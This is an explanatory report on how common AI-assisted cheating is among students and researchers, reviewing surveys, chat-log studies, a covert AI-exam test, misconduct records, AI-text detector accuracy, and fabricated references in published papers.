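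Cheating with AI was more common outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. One plausible reason is that chatbots in early 2024 could write a passable essay more reliably than they could solve a long physics problem. If so, the gap may have narrowed as models have become much better at mathematics and programming.

### Hidden use

Students also hide AI use that may be legitimate. For *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), researchers interviewed 19 computing students about shame and guilt. The students overwhelmingly concealed their AI use from classmates and instructors, though eight were comfortable telling close friends or mentioning it where others were using AI openly. Some closed tabs or dimmed their screens when other people were near. The students felt guilty about hiding their AI use, but this did not make them more open.

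An article in Times Higher Education cites a study in which 57% of students said they hid their AI use even when they believed it was legitimate, and 62% felt that lecturers automatically suspected them. Students who hide their AI use are therefore not necessarily cheating, and surveys may underestimate AI use even when they ask about it neutrally.

It's unclear how much too low the figures are, because hiding a screen from a classmate is different from lying on an anonymous form. A student who fears her lecturer's opinion may be willing to tell a researcher the truth if nobody can trace the answer. Students in the Pew survey had more reason for caution, since the polling company recruited them through their parents. Even so, 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, while about half of the parents said their child did.

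### What students believe about other students

The most alarming figures come from questions about other people. In the Pew survey, 34% of teenagers said students at their school used chatbots to cheat extremely or very often, and 25% said somewhat often, for a total of 59%. Another 14% said it happened rarely or never, and 15% weren't sure.

This tells us little about how many students cheat, because many people can know about the same few cases. Suppose 30 of a school's 1,000 students have a chatbot write their homework every week. All 1,000 could truthfully say that this happens often, although only 3% of them do it.

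Among teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork, 76% said that cheating happened regularly, compared with 59% of all teenagers surveyed, so the rate among the rest must have been about 39%. Users may know more about what their classmates do, or they may assume that others behave as they do. Some may also go to schools where chatbot use of all kinds is more common.

Researchers at the University of Chicago asked 338 undergraduates about their own and other students' use of AI. According to The Hechinger Report, 60% said they used AI tools, but 90% believed the average student on campus did. The researchers suspect that students under-report their own use out of shame. They also suggest that students overestimate others' use because they often hear about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops.

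Both may be true, but the 30-point gap is weak evidence for either. If 60% of students use AI, then the average student does use it, and the 90% who say so are right. To find out whether students overestimate AI use, researchers need to ask for a number. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) surveyed students at Middlebury College and asked what share of Middlebury students used AI for schoolwork. Researchers can compare the answers directly with the share who say they use it themselves.

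Students who overestimate how much their peers cheat may become more likely to cheat themselves. The Hechinger Report compares this to binge drinking at American colleges, where students tended to think their peers drank more than they did. Some colleges responded by publicising how many students drank moderately, and some public health officials say heavy drinking then fell. *Generative AI-related academic misconduct among medical students*, a survey in China, found that believing other students misused AI was among the strongest predictors of misusing it oneself. But the students were surveyed only once, and those who cheat may persuade themselves afterwards that everyone else does too.

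### What lecturers believe

Many lecturers seem to believe students use chatbots much more intensively than they do, according to a study by researchers at the University of Manchester and the University of the Basque Country. In November 2026, pressetext reported on the study in *Studenten nutzen KI nur selten zum Betrügen* ("Students rarely use AI to cheat").

It is hard to know what students "really do". If the researchers relied on students' own answers, part of the gap between those answers and lecturers' guesses could come from students under-reporting, which would have the same effect as lecturers guessing too high.

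Times Higher Education's *Students ‘not using AI as much as academics think’* (2024) reports a British survey in which the online-course company Coursera questioned 1,000 students and 501 academics. The academics thought students used AI for 43% of their university work, while the students put it at 24%. A year later, students said they used it for almost half of their study activities, according to Workplace Insight's *Student AI use doubles while confidence amongst university educators slips*. By then the academics' 2024 estimate would have been about right or slightly low. Either student use doubled in a year or students became readier to admit it.

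Song (2026), in *Still emerging*, surveyed staff and students at a single university and found that staff varied widely in how much they used AI and how well they understood it. Many would have struggled to recognise good educational uses of AI or to tell how far students were using it in those ways. Students most consistently reported using AI to improve their language and produce text, which could mean anything from correcting grammar to having an essay written.

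Denkin (2024), in *On Perception of Prevalence of Cheating and Usage of Generative AI*, surveyed teachers in the information technology department at Uppsala University in Sweden. They generally did not think cheating was very common, and most did not equate using AI with cheating. But they strongly believed that cheating was increasing, and the university's records of cheating investigations up to 2023 supported this belief. The number of investigations also depends on how hard teachers look for cheating, so the records are not entirely independent of teachers' beliefs.

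### When the rules are unclear

Students can accurately report whether they have cheated only if they know what counts as cheating. In *Student and Teacher Views on Cheating in High School*, about half of 85 American high-school students said they had cheated unintentionally. The survey covered cheating in general, and chatbots have probably made it harder to tell what counts.

According to the College Board, nearly 40% of high schools ban generative AI, 13% encourage it in all classes, and one in five allow it but have no formal policy. A school's policy may also apply differently from class to class. Researchers writing in Stuff, a South African technology magazine, reported that the university students they spoke to all knew that pasting ChatGPT's text into an assignment was cheating, but were unsure about asking it for feedback on a paragraph or for a list of arguments to follow up. Different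 lecturers gave them different answers.

Denise Pope, one of the Stanford researchers, told the Stanford Graduate School of Education that students in her focus groups wondered why they couldn't get the same help with a paper from ChatGPT as from a parent or tutor. Schools had never treated such help from a parent or tutor as cheating. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media, an organisation that studies young people and technology, told Education Week (2026) that both teachers and students find it hard to say where appropriate use ends.

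Confusion about the rules can raise or lower the amount of cheating that students report. A student who wrongly thinks she had permission won't report cheating, while one who feels guilty about permitted help may report cheating that didn't happen. Confusion probably also widens the gap between what students say about themselves and what they say about others. A pupil may regard her own request for an outline as ordinary help but assume that a classmate with ChatGPT on his screen is cheating.

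### Has AI added to cheating or replaced older forms?

Students copied homework and bought essays long before ChatGPT, so a student who cheats with a chatbot might have cheated anyway. Phi Delta Kappan, an education magazine, cites studies from 2009 to 2012 in which more than 80% of high-school students had cheated in some way. With rates already that high, the share of students who cheat had limited room to grow.

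The best evidence comes from American high schools where Pope, Victor Lee and their colleagues have asked about the same acts over several years. *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023) reported their early finding that cheating had stayed about the same or fallen slightly since ChatGPT's release. A comparison of the same schools before and after the release also found that overall cheating was fairly stable. Challenge Success, the non-profit that Pope co-founded, reported that some changes depended on the type of cheating.

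Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* by surveying 4,354 students at six high schools about a year and a half after the release. They concluded that the spread of AI had not changed the patterns of academic integrity at the schools. School staff, however, frequently tell Challenge Success (2026) that they believe students are cheating more because chatbots are so easy to use.

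Both could be right, because the share of students who cheat is a poor measure of how much cheating goes on. Suppose 65 of 100 students each copy one homework assignment a month. After chatbots arrive, the same 65 students each copy one assignment a month and have a chatbot write two more. The share who cheat is still 65%, but the number of dishonest assignments has tripled from 65 to 195. A teacher would notice the increase, but it wouldn't show up in a survey that records only whether each student has cheated.

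Of about 360 Chinese medical students surveyed, 64 (17.8%) reported the AI-related behaviour that the researchers used as their main measure of misconduct. Of these, 37 also reported older forms of misconduct and 27 did not. If AI had simply replaced older cheating, one would expect few students to report both, so the paper rejects replacement as the only explanation.

The 27 who reported only AI-related behaviour may not be new cheats. Some might have copied from friends if chatbots hadn't existed, and some may not have cheated at all, since the questions did not establish whether they had permission to use AI. Among the 37 who reported both, AI may have replaced some of the copying without ending it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow the same students for several years and ask how often they committed each act.

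The finding that AI has not increased cheating in high schools is also becoming dated. The survey by Chen and colleagues covers students in about spring 2024, before the large rise in chatbot use that Pew measured between 2024 and 2025. Cheating could have remained stable while a minority of students used ChatGPT for schoolwork, then increased once most did.

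## Student transcripts, submitted work and misconduct records

Surveys depend on what students remember and what they will admit. Researchers can avoid both problems by recording what students type into a chatbot during a course, or by comparing their conversations with the work they hand in. Universities also keep records such as exam scripts, grades and misconduct findings. These sources cover few students compared with a chatbot company's traffic, but somebody usually knows who the students are, what the assignment was and what the rules allowed.

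### Chat logs from a programming course

For *The StudyChat Dataset* (McNichols, Ikram and Lan, 2026), researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst built a close copy of ChatGPT for students in an advanced course on artificial intelligence. Over two semesters in 2024 and 2025, 203 of the 295 students agreed to let the researchers keep their conversations. Students could use the chatbot however they liked on seven programming assignments, and the instructions stressed that their use of it wouldn't affect their grades.

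The students sent 16,851 messages, an average of 83 each, and GPT-4.1 sorted them by purpose. About 31% were questions about general concepts, such as how to use a programming library, and 26% asked the chatbot to write something. Of the 4,336 writing requests, 2,534 were for code and 1,340 for English text, such as the reports students had to write about their programs. On a sample of 154 messages, GPT-4.1's labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers (a kappa of 0.58), though the readers agreed with one another no better.

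The course allowed all of these requests, so none of them was cheating. The rate of misuse in the same messages would be very different under other rules.

| What the course bans | Messages that break the rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the actual rule) | 0% |
| AI-written English | 8% |
| AI-written English and code | 23% |
| All use of chatbots | 100% |

Students would presumably have asked for different things under a stricter rule, so the lower rows aren't predictions.

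McNichols and colleagues also report that students who had the chatbot write their reports did worse in exams, which they took without it. The evidence is thin. The researchers sorted the students from autumn 2024 into four groups by how they used the chatbot. The 16 who relied on it most for writing, including English text, averaged 83.8 in the exams, against 89 for students who asked mainly about programming concepts. With groups this small and scores this spread out, a gap of five points could easily be due to chance. Knowing which group students were in did not significantly improve predictions of their scores.

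In autumn 2023, before chatbots were familiar, Zheng, Hao and colleagues gave students at Johns Hopkins University access to GPT-4 during short quizzes in mathematics, science, economics and public health (*Do Students Rely on AI?*, 2025). Of the 216 students assigned to use it, 182 did, in 315 conversations, and they followed its advice in about 52% of those conversations. By the paper's counts, students got 51% of the questions right when they followed the advice and 33% when they didn't. GPT-4's answers were factually wrong in 17.8% of cases.

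The researchers found little sign that students pasted in the quiz questions to get a quick answer. The average similarity between a student's prompts and the quiz question was 0.50 (standard deviation 0.23), where 1 would mean identical text. Most students therefore did not copy the question, but up to about one conversation in six could still have contained an exact copy.

### From the chat to the homework

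A log of requests doesn't show what students did with the answers. In *What the submission does not show*, Kontorovich and Wallach (2026) followed 23 first-year linear algebra students at a teacher-training college in Israel. Three homework assignments each included a task that they had to do with a chatbot of their choice. Students handed in screenshots of the whole conversation with their solution, and the researchers compared the two in 59 cases.

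In 14 cases (24%), the student submitted the chatbot's answer unchanged. In another 39 (66%), the student made minor changes, such as rewording or shortening it. Students substantially changed the mathematics in only two cases (3%) and discarded the chatbot's answer in four (7%). Several students explained that they had discarded an answer because it was wrong.

90% of the homework was close to what a chatbot had written. The conversations behind it varied much more. Some students pasted in the problem and asked for a solution. Others asked what a term meant, or proposed their own idea and asked whether it was right. The table groups the conversations by what the student mainly asked for.

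| Main use of the chatbot | Conversations | Answer copied unchanged | Answer copied or slightly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 17 | 9 | 16 |
| Explaining terms or checking ideas | 30 | 4 | 27 |
| A mixture that included solving | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 59 | 14 | 53 |

Students who asked for explanations or checks were much less likely to copy the chatbot's answer unchanged, but nearly all of them still submitted something close to it. One student, whom the paper calls Hanna, asked the chatbot to explain two terms and check a conjecture before she asked for the solution. She then submitted the solution with small changes. A teacher who saw only her homework could not have told that she had done any thinking herself.

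Whether this matters depends on the course's rule. If the course had banned chatbots, Hanna would have broken the rule just as much as the student who pasted in the problem. If it had required students to try the problem themselves before getting help, the teacher would have needed her chat log to confirm that she had.

The 66% who made minor changes may include some who did little more than fix formulas, which were often scrambled because Hebrew runs from right to left. The third task also asked students to explain a given proof, which made it easy to hand in the chatbot's explanation, and nobody changed it much.

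Ten of the 15 students who completed all three tasks changed their main way of using the chatbot from one task to another. The study can't show why, because the tasks differed in content and came in a fixed order. But a teacher who catches a student copying one answer can't infer much about how that student did the rest of the homework.

### What students do and what they report

Researchers can also use chat logs to check how accurately students describe their AI use. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the spring of 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. In each time slot, the students in one room could use AI and those in another could not. The researchers kept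 the ChatGPT logs and, about a week later, asked students what they had used AI for.

| Use of AI, among students allowed it | ChatGPT logs | Students' own reports |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% |
| Drafting | 29% | 17% |
| Editing | 23% | 14% |

In the logs, 1.7 times as many students had AI draft text as reported doing so. The experiment allowed this, so they had no rule-breaking to hide. Some may have forgotten after a week, and others may not have counted a paragraph or two as drafting. A language model also classified the logs and will have made some mistakes. Even so, the gap is reason to suspect that surveys miss a good deal of AI writing, and students have more reason to stay quiet when a course forbids it.

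The experiment also tested what the students had learned. Those with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test straight after the essay, which everyone was supposed to take without help. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who only had it write for them.

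This last comparison is weak because students chose how to use AI, and those who wanted it to write for them may already have been less interested in the subject. Also, only 9% of the students who used AI, probably six or seven people, had it do the work without also using it as a tutor.

The study also contains some evidence of rule-breaking. Students couldn't use notes, the internet or AI during the test, but those who had been allowed to use AI for the essay were more likely to break these rules. The difference was 5.6 percentage points according to the proctors, which could be chance, and 9.6 points according to the students themselves. One possible reason is that these students already had ChatGPT open in a browser tab. If the students' reports are accurate, the two proctors in each room missed some of the violations. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the violations account for about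 a fifth of the immediate gain in test scores. Neither the proctors nor the students reported any violations on the later test.

### Observed students with permission

In all these studies, the students knew that somebody would see their conversations, and nearly all the recorded use was permitted. The logs therefore show mainly what students do when they have nothing to hide. Being observed probably makes students look more studious, but permission probably encourages them to ask for whole programs or essays that they would hesitate to request under a ban. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

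Students could also keep some of their use out of the record. At Amherst, nearly a third of the class declined to take part, and any student could open another chatbot. McNichols and colleagues allowed unrestricted use partly to discourage students from going elsewhere. In the linear algebra course, a student could have got the solution in one conversation and staged a more thoughtful one for the teacher. Kontorovich and Wallach can't rule this out, but requests to solve the problem appeared in 70% of the conversations, so most students evidently didn't mind their teacher seeing such a request.

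### AI-written exams under invented names

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) at the University of Reading avoided the problem of observing cheating by doing it themselves. In the summer of 2023, they had the university create accounts for 33 invented psychology students. They used GPT-4 to answer five online take-home exams and, without the markers' knowledge, submitted 63 AI-written scripts alongside 1,134 real ones.

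The researchers made no attempt to disguise the text. They removed any reference lists, which the exams didn't require, and added basic formatting to the essays. The markers flagged only four of the 63 scripts, so 94% went unflagged. They flagged none of the 17 longer essays. Only two of the flags mentioned AI. With so few scripts, the true detection rate could be about 2% to 15%.

The AI scripts also earned higher grades than real students' scripts, on average by just over half the gap between one degree class and the next (a lower and an upper second, for example). They did worse only in the final-year module, which had three AI scripts.

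These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is long out of date and markers have had three more years to get used to AI writing. In 2023 the markers had general advice on spotting suspicious answers, such as looking for material the course hadn't covered, but the exam system had no AI detector.

*The Impact Of Generative AI On Academic Integrity Of Authentic Assessments* (Kofinas et al., 2025), a later study, tested "authentic" assessments, which imitate tasks from working life and which some teachers had hoped would be harder to hand over to a chatbot. AI-written work got past experienced markers here too. According to the University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust*, the markers couldn't reliably distinguish human, AI-modified and AI-generated work even when told to look for AI. This suggests that the main problem in the earlier study was not that markers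 didn't know to look for it. The markers in the later study also wrongly suspected some human work and accepted some AI work.

Neither study shows how many students cheat. The Reading team could not tell which of the 1,134 real scripts contained AI writing. They argue that use must have been widespread, citing the more than 150,000 connections to ChatGPT that the University of Glasgow logged between May and the end of August 2023. But one person can make hundreds of connections, and those months include much of the summer holiday. If many real students did use AI, the advantage of an AI-written script over an honest one is larger than the test measured, because some of the "real" scripts also contained AI writing.

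### Proven cases

Misconduct records count cases that a university has investigated and judged, so they are stronger evidence of cheating than logs or surveys. The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025) found almost 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI at UK universities in 2023–24, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. The newspaper sent Freedom of Information requests to 155 universities, and 131 responded, according to NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025). DESIblitz reported that early figures for the following year suggested about 7.5 cases per 1,000.

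Rates of proven misconduct are far below what students admit to. Of habitual AI users, 5.2% told Edinburgh Napier's researchers that they usually ignored bans. That is ten times the rate of proven cases in 2023–24, and it excludes those who cheat only occasionally.

The number of proven cases depends on three things:

proven cases = acts of cheating × share flagged × share of flagged acts that the university can prove

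Suppose 100 of a university's 1,000 students each cheat once with a chatbot. If markers flag 6% of AI-written work, as they did at the University of Reading, and the university can prove half of the flagged cases, it will record three cases. If training helps markers flag 12% the next year, it will record six, even though the same number of students cheated.

The rise from 1.6 to 5.1 could reflect more cheating, more vigilance or both. Cheating very likely increased somewhat, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after the first of the two academic years had begun. But markers were also learning what to look for, and universities were still deciding how to record such cases.

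The Guardian also found that traditional plagiarism had declined markedly. A student who once copied from a website may now use a chatbot, and if she is caught, her case is recorded as AI misconduct instead of plagiarism. The case may also go unrecorded, because AI use is harder to prove. With plagiarism, a university can find the source and compare the two texts, but a chatbot's text usually has no such source. Scarfe, who led the Reading test, told the newspaper that he imagined the proven cases were "the tip of the iceberg".

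Exam results can arouse suspicion even when no marker has flagged an individual script. According to Fox News' *Ivy League professor rips university for lackluster response to alleged mass AI* (2026), Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, reported that 40 of his students had suspiciously earned perfect scores on a 2026 midterm. Stauffer (2026) writes in a commentary blog post, *College Professor's Clever AI Trap Uncovers Rampant Cheating*, that the class average was 96, compared with 65 to 80 in earlier years.

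A jump of at least 16 points is hard to explain by chance, but the cheating remains an allegation because an easier exam or leaked questions could also raise the average. The scores also don't show who cheated, since some of the 40 students may have known the answers. A closely supervised exam for the same students would be more informative. If the average fell back to its old level, cheating on the first exam would be the most likely explanation, though this still wouldn't prove that any particular student cheated.

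### How well AI-text detectors work

Many universities have hoped that software could find AI-written work that markers miss. An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, or how much of it. The first detectors performed poorly. OpenAI withdrew its own, which had recognised only 26% of AI-written texts, according to Scarfe and colleagues. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker universities widely use, at first claimed that its detector caught 97% of ChatGPT's writing and wrongly flagged less than 1% of human writing. It later acknowledged that results in real use differed from its laboratory results, and that false positives were more common when the detector judged less than 20% of a document to be AI-written.

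More recent tests give better results for text that is entirely human or entirely AI. Luckhurst's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), in Times Higher Education, describes a study in which the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays through Turnitin. Some were written entirely by people, some entirely by ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, and others were mixtures. Luckhurst writes that Turnitin flagged none of the entirely human essays as containing AI writing.

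This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if people had written all 81 essays, a detector that wrongly flags 3.6% of human work would have a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them. At a university that checks 50,000 honest essays a year, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean 500 false alarms. The share of flags that are wrong also rises as cheating becomes rarer.

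Turnitin did worse on the mixed essays. It may overstate light use of AI and understate heavy use, according to the study. This is a serious weakness, because real submissions are often mixtures. In the linear algebra course, two thirds of the solutions were a chatbot's answer with minor changes. Rules also often depend on how much AI a student used, for example by allowing it to correct grammar but not to write paragraphs. A detector that gets the amount wrong could make an honest student appear to have broken the rule.

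Contractor and Reyes used another detector, Pangram. They cite a 2025 comparison of four detectors by Jabarian and Imas, who found that Pangram made almost no errors of either kind, even on AI text that a "humanizer" program had rewritten to disguise it. The Middlebury essays provide a further check. Access to AI raised the average share of text that Pangram flagged by 22.2 percentage points. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the difference between the two groups disappeared.

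Comparing the rates at which a detector flags two groups' writing is a much safer use of it than accusing a student. If Pangram wrongly flags some human writing, it should do so about equally in both groups, so subtracting one group's rate from the other's removes most of the error. A disciplinary panel judging one essay has only that essay's score and can't correct for error this way, and the student may have no way to show that the score is wrong.

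### Non-native writers

AI detectors may wrongly flag some groups of students more often than others. Scarfe and colleagues cite evidence that detectors flag the work of non-native English writers as AI-generated more often than that of native speakers. This is likely because detectors look for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple sentences. An overall false-positive rate can hide this difference. If one student in ten is a non-native speaker, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of them and 0.5% of native speakers, its overall rate is still below 1%.

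This evidence dates from before mid-2024, so we can't infer much from it about how large the difference is with the latest detectors. The Middlebury experiment doesn't help estimate it, because it used Pangram only to compare groups of students with and without AI.

In *Catching the wrong students*, a blog post for the Higher Education Policy Institute, Aformeziem argues that UK universities still treat academic integrity as a problem of detection and that this harms international students. The post draws on cases published in July 2025 by the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales. Such cases show that unfair procedures happen, but they can't show how often, because they include only students who complained and took the matter beyond their university.

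Teachers who distrust detectors may compare an essay with the student's earlier work instead. The University of Sydney warns that informal methods of spotting AI use can penalise students for getting better at writing or for changing their style. This could particularly affect students whose English improves quickly during their course.

### From detectors to interviews

Newcastle University will stop using Turnitin after the 2026–27 academic year, according to *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026). Southampton and Westminster have also decided not to renew their contracts, and several other universities are considering doing the same. These decisions come amid doubts about how well the company is adapting to AI, but they aren't only about AI detection, because Turnitin also checks for ordinary plagiarism.

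The higher-education news site Wonkhe read the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities for *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026). It found that the procedures increasingly rely on students' declarations of AI use, vivas (interviews in which students answer questions about their work) and admissions of guilt, and that they have fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect.

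None of these requires a detector, but each has a weakness. A declaration depends on the student's honesty, and many students hide AI use even when they believe it is legitimate. A viva tests whether a student understands the work, not whether she wrote it. Hanna could probably have explained her solution well, even though a chatbot had written most of it. A nervous student who wrote every word might do badly, especially in a second language.

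The reliability of a student's confession depends on what the university offers in return. If confessing brings a warning but contesting the charge and losing means failing the course, some innocent students will confess. Guilty students who know the university has little evidence have good reason to deny everything.

Misconduct figures will also become harder to compare over time as universities move away from detectors. A university that drops its detector and waits for students to admit cheating may record fewer cases than it did in 2024, even if its students use chatbots to cheat more often.

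## Fabricated and machine-written research in the scholarly record

Published research is easier to check than student essays because anyone can read the papers and look up their references. But people often fail to distinguish between four uses of chatbots. A researcher may write a paper herself and have a chatbot correct the English. She may have it draft whole sections without saying so. She may cite articles that it made up. Or she may have it write up a study that nobody carried out.

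Only the last of these is always misconduct. Language editing is widely accepted and helps researchers who are not native speakers of English. Undisclosed drafting breaks the rules if the journal requires disclosure. Whether invented references are misconduct under the American federal rule depends on what the author knew. The largest published figures, which suggest that chatbots were used in most new papers, include harmless editing.

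### Estimating chatbot use from vocabulary

Chatbots overuse certain words. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) used this pattern to estimate how many biomedical abstracts had been written or edited with a chatbot. They counted the words in 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and compared each word's frequency in 2024 with the frequency expected from its trend before ChatGPT. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected.

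Kobak and colleagues concluded that chatbots had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, based on 379 style words that became unusually common that year. Most of these words were verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper on any subject. New subjects also change the vocabulary of science, but they mostly add nouns, as the Covid pandemic did with "coronavirus".

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, refined the method and applied it to 1.2 million full papers. In their example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, while the earlier trend predicted 33%, so chatbots must have added the word to at least 17% of abstracts.

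They must also have edited some abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. If they had edited only 170, and all of those contained the word, a third of the other 830 would contain it too, for a total of only about 444. To reach 500, chatbots must have edited at least 254:

share edited ≥ (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 25%

This is a minimum because it assumes that every edited abstract contains "these". If only 60% do, the share edited rises to 63% (0.17 ÷ 0.27). Holzwarth and colleagues therefore used large sets of words, so that almost any text edited by a chatbot would contain at least one of them. They estimated that chatbots had edited 68% of abstracts in December 2025 and 89% of full papers. The yearly figures for full papers were 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025.

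The method's weak point is its prediction of how people would have written without chatbots. When the set of words is large, most human-written papers also contain at least one of them, so a small error in the prediction can change the result a lot. For example, if 98.9% of papers contain a word from the set and the trend predicted 90%, the formula gives 89%. If people would have reached 95% on their own, perhaps because they had picked up words from reading chatbots' prose, the result falls to 78%. That would still be a large majority. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, more than 70% of respondents said they used these tools for help with writing.

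These estimates don't show how much of a paper a chatbot wrote, since one paragraph polished by a chatbot can be enough for the paper to count. Language editing probably explains a good part of the total. In 2025 the estimate was 72% for countries where most people are not native English speakers and 37% for those where most are. However, Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting the words chatbots overuse. The method can't identify which individual papers involved a chatbot or distinguish ChatGPT's influence from Claude's or Gemini's.

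### Papers with the chatbot's phrases left in

Some authors paste in a chatbot's reply without reading it. In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (2024), Haider and colleagues searched for two stock phrases from chatbot replies of the time, both about the chatbot's knowledge being out of date. They found 227 papers with at least one of the phrases, and judged that 139 involved deceptive or undeclared use of a chatbot. Of these, 89 were in journals outside the main indexes, 19 were in indexed journals, 19 were student papers and 12 were working papers.

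Although the title includes the word "fabricated", a leftover chatbot phrase shows only that a chatbot wrote some of the text and that nobody proofread it properly. Haider and colleagues read all 139 papers and thought that almost all of them probably contained chatbot text throughout, but they did not investigate whether the authors had done the research. Most of these cases are therefore better evidence of undisclosed chatbot use in drafting than of invented studies.

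The search can't give a rate either, because it catches only the most careless authors, and deleting one sentence is enough to escape it. Newer chatbots that can search the web are also less likely to include an apology for being out of date, so the same search would probably find fewer new papers today even if undisclosed drafting had become more common.

### References to papers that don't exist

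An invented reference is easier to check for, because the cited work either exists or doesn't. Nature (2026) reported that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac came across a citation of his own work that looked wrong. The cited title resembled that of a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) that he had never formally published. But the citation gave the journal as *Nature*, and its identifying code did not lead to his preprint.

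The most carefully checked count of invented references comes from research on language technology. For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) collected all 17,842 papers from three major conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. They used software to extract the references and look up their titles in databases, then searched by hand for the works it couldn't find. They counted a reference as invented if they found no such paper, or only a similar one that differed in at least two details, such as the title and the authors.

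They found 20 papers with invented references in 2024 and 275 in 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.59% of papers. More than half of the 2025 cases were at EMNLP, the last of the year's conferences, where 3.7% of papers had invented references. These counts are minimums, because the search concentrated on references that mentioned one of the conferences or arXiv, the largest preprint site.

The hand-checking made a great difference. Only a tenth of the papers that the software flagged turned out to contain an invented reference.

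| References the software couldn't find | Papers | Papers with a confirmed invented reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% |

A conference that rejected every flagged paper would have punished about nine honest authors for each one who had cited a non-existent work. If it had acted only on papers with four or more missing references, it would usually have been right but would have missed 80% of the papers that cited non-existent works.

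The same trend appears on a smaller scale in computing education research. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, all from the most recent part of its collection. At the field's SIGCSE conference, the number of invented references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. One paper at another conference contained seven.

### How common are invented references?

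Two much larger studies show that fabricated references are increasing quickly, but their totals differ widely. A group led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University examined papers indexed in PubMed. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives the group's total as 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

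Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2020 to 2025 in three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a free archive of mostly journal articles. They estimate that these four sources gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

| Archive | Invented references as share of all references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
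| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedicine) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for PubMed Central in that one month is twice the number that Topaz's group found in more than three years of biomedical papers. A difference this large must come mainly from the methods. Topaz's group used AI to examine suspicious references and separate fabrications from formatting problems such as shortened titles. Zhao and colleagues measure how many references have no match in the databases and treat the rise since chatbots appeared as the number invented, without deciding whether any particular reference is invented. If 0.5% had no match before 2023 and 0.9% had none later, they would attribute the extra 0.4% to chatbots.

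This catches invented references that a cautious checker would let through, but it would also count real works that had become harder to match for some other reason. Zhao and colleagues think their figure is too low because they check only titles, so a reference with a real title and false authors passes their test. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example of such a reference. All four studies found a rise, so it is well established, but the true number could lie anywhere in a wide range.

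Chatbots are very likely the main cause of the increase in invented references. On arXiv, papers with more signs of chatbot writing also had more invented references. Most of the increase came from papers in which only a few references could not be found, and the share of papers with at least half missing grew much less. This looks more like authors accepting a chatbot's suggestions without checking them than people faking whole papers. These authors tended to have published less before, and may have known their field's literature less well.

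Even so, an invented reference doesn't prove that a paper's author used a chatbot or meant to deceive. Sakai and colleagues note that authors may copy a false entry from Google Scholar or from reference-management software. They recommend that conferences give authors tools to check their references before submission and agree on preventive measures, rather than punish them immediately.

Existing checks stop only a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 papers that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that the share of invented references in them had reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. However, the moderators don't systematically check reference lists, and the researchers estimate that 78.8% of invented references got past them. Journals caught an even smaller share. When the researchers checked the published versions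 of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, 85.3% of the invented ones remained.

### Formulaic studies of real data

A paper can have real references and real data and still be nearly worthless. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, studied papers based on NHANES, a large American health survey whose data anyone can download. They found 341 papers with a simple design that links one factor, such as vitamin D, to one condition, such as depression. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

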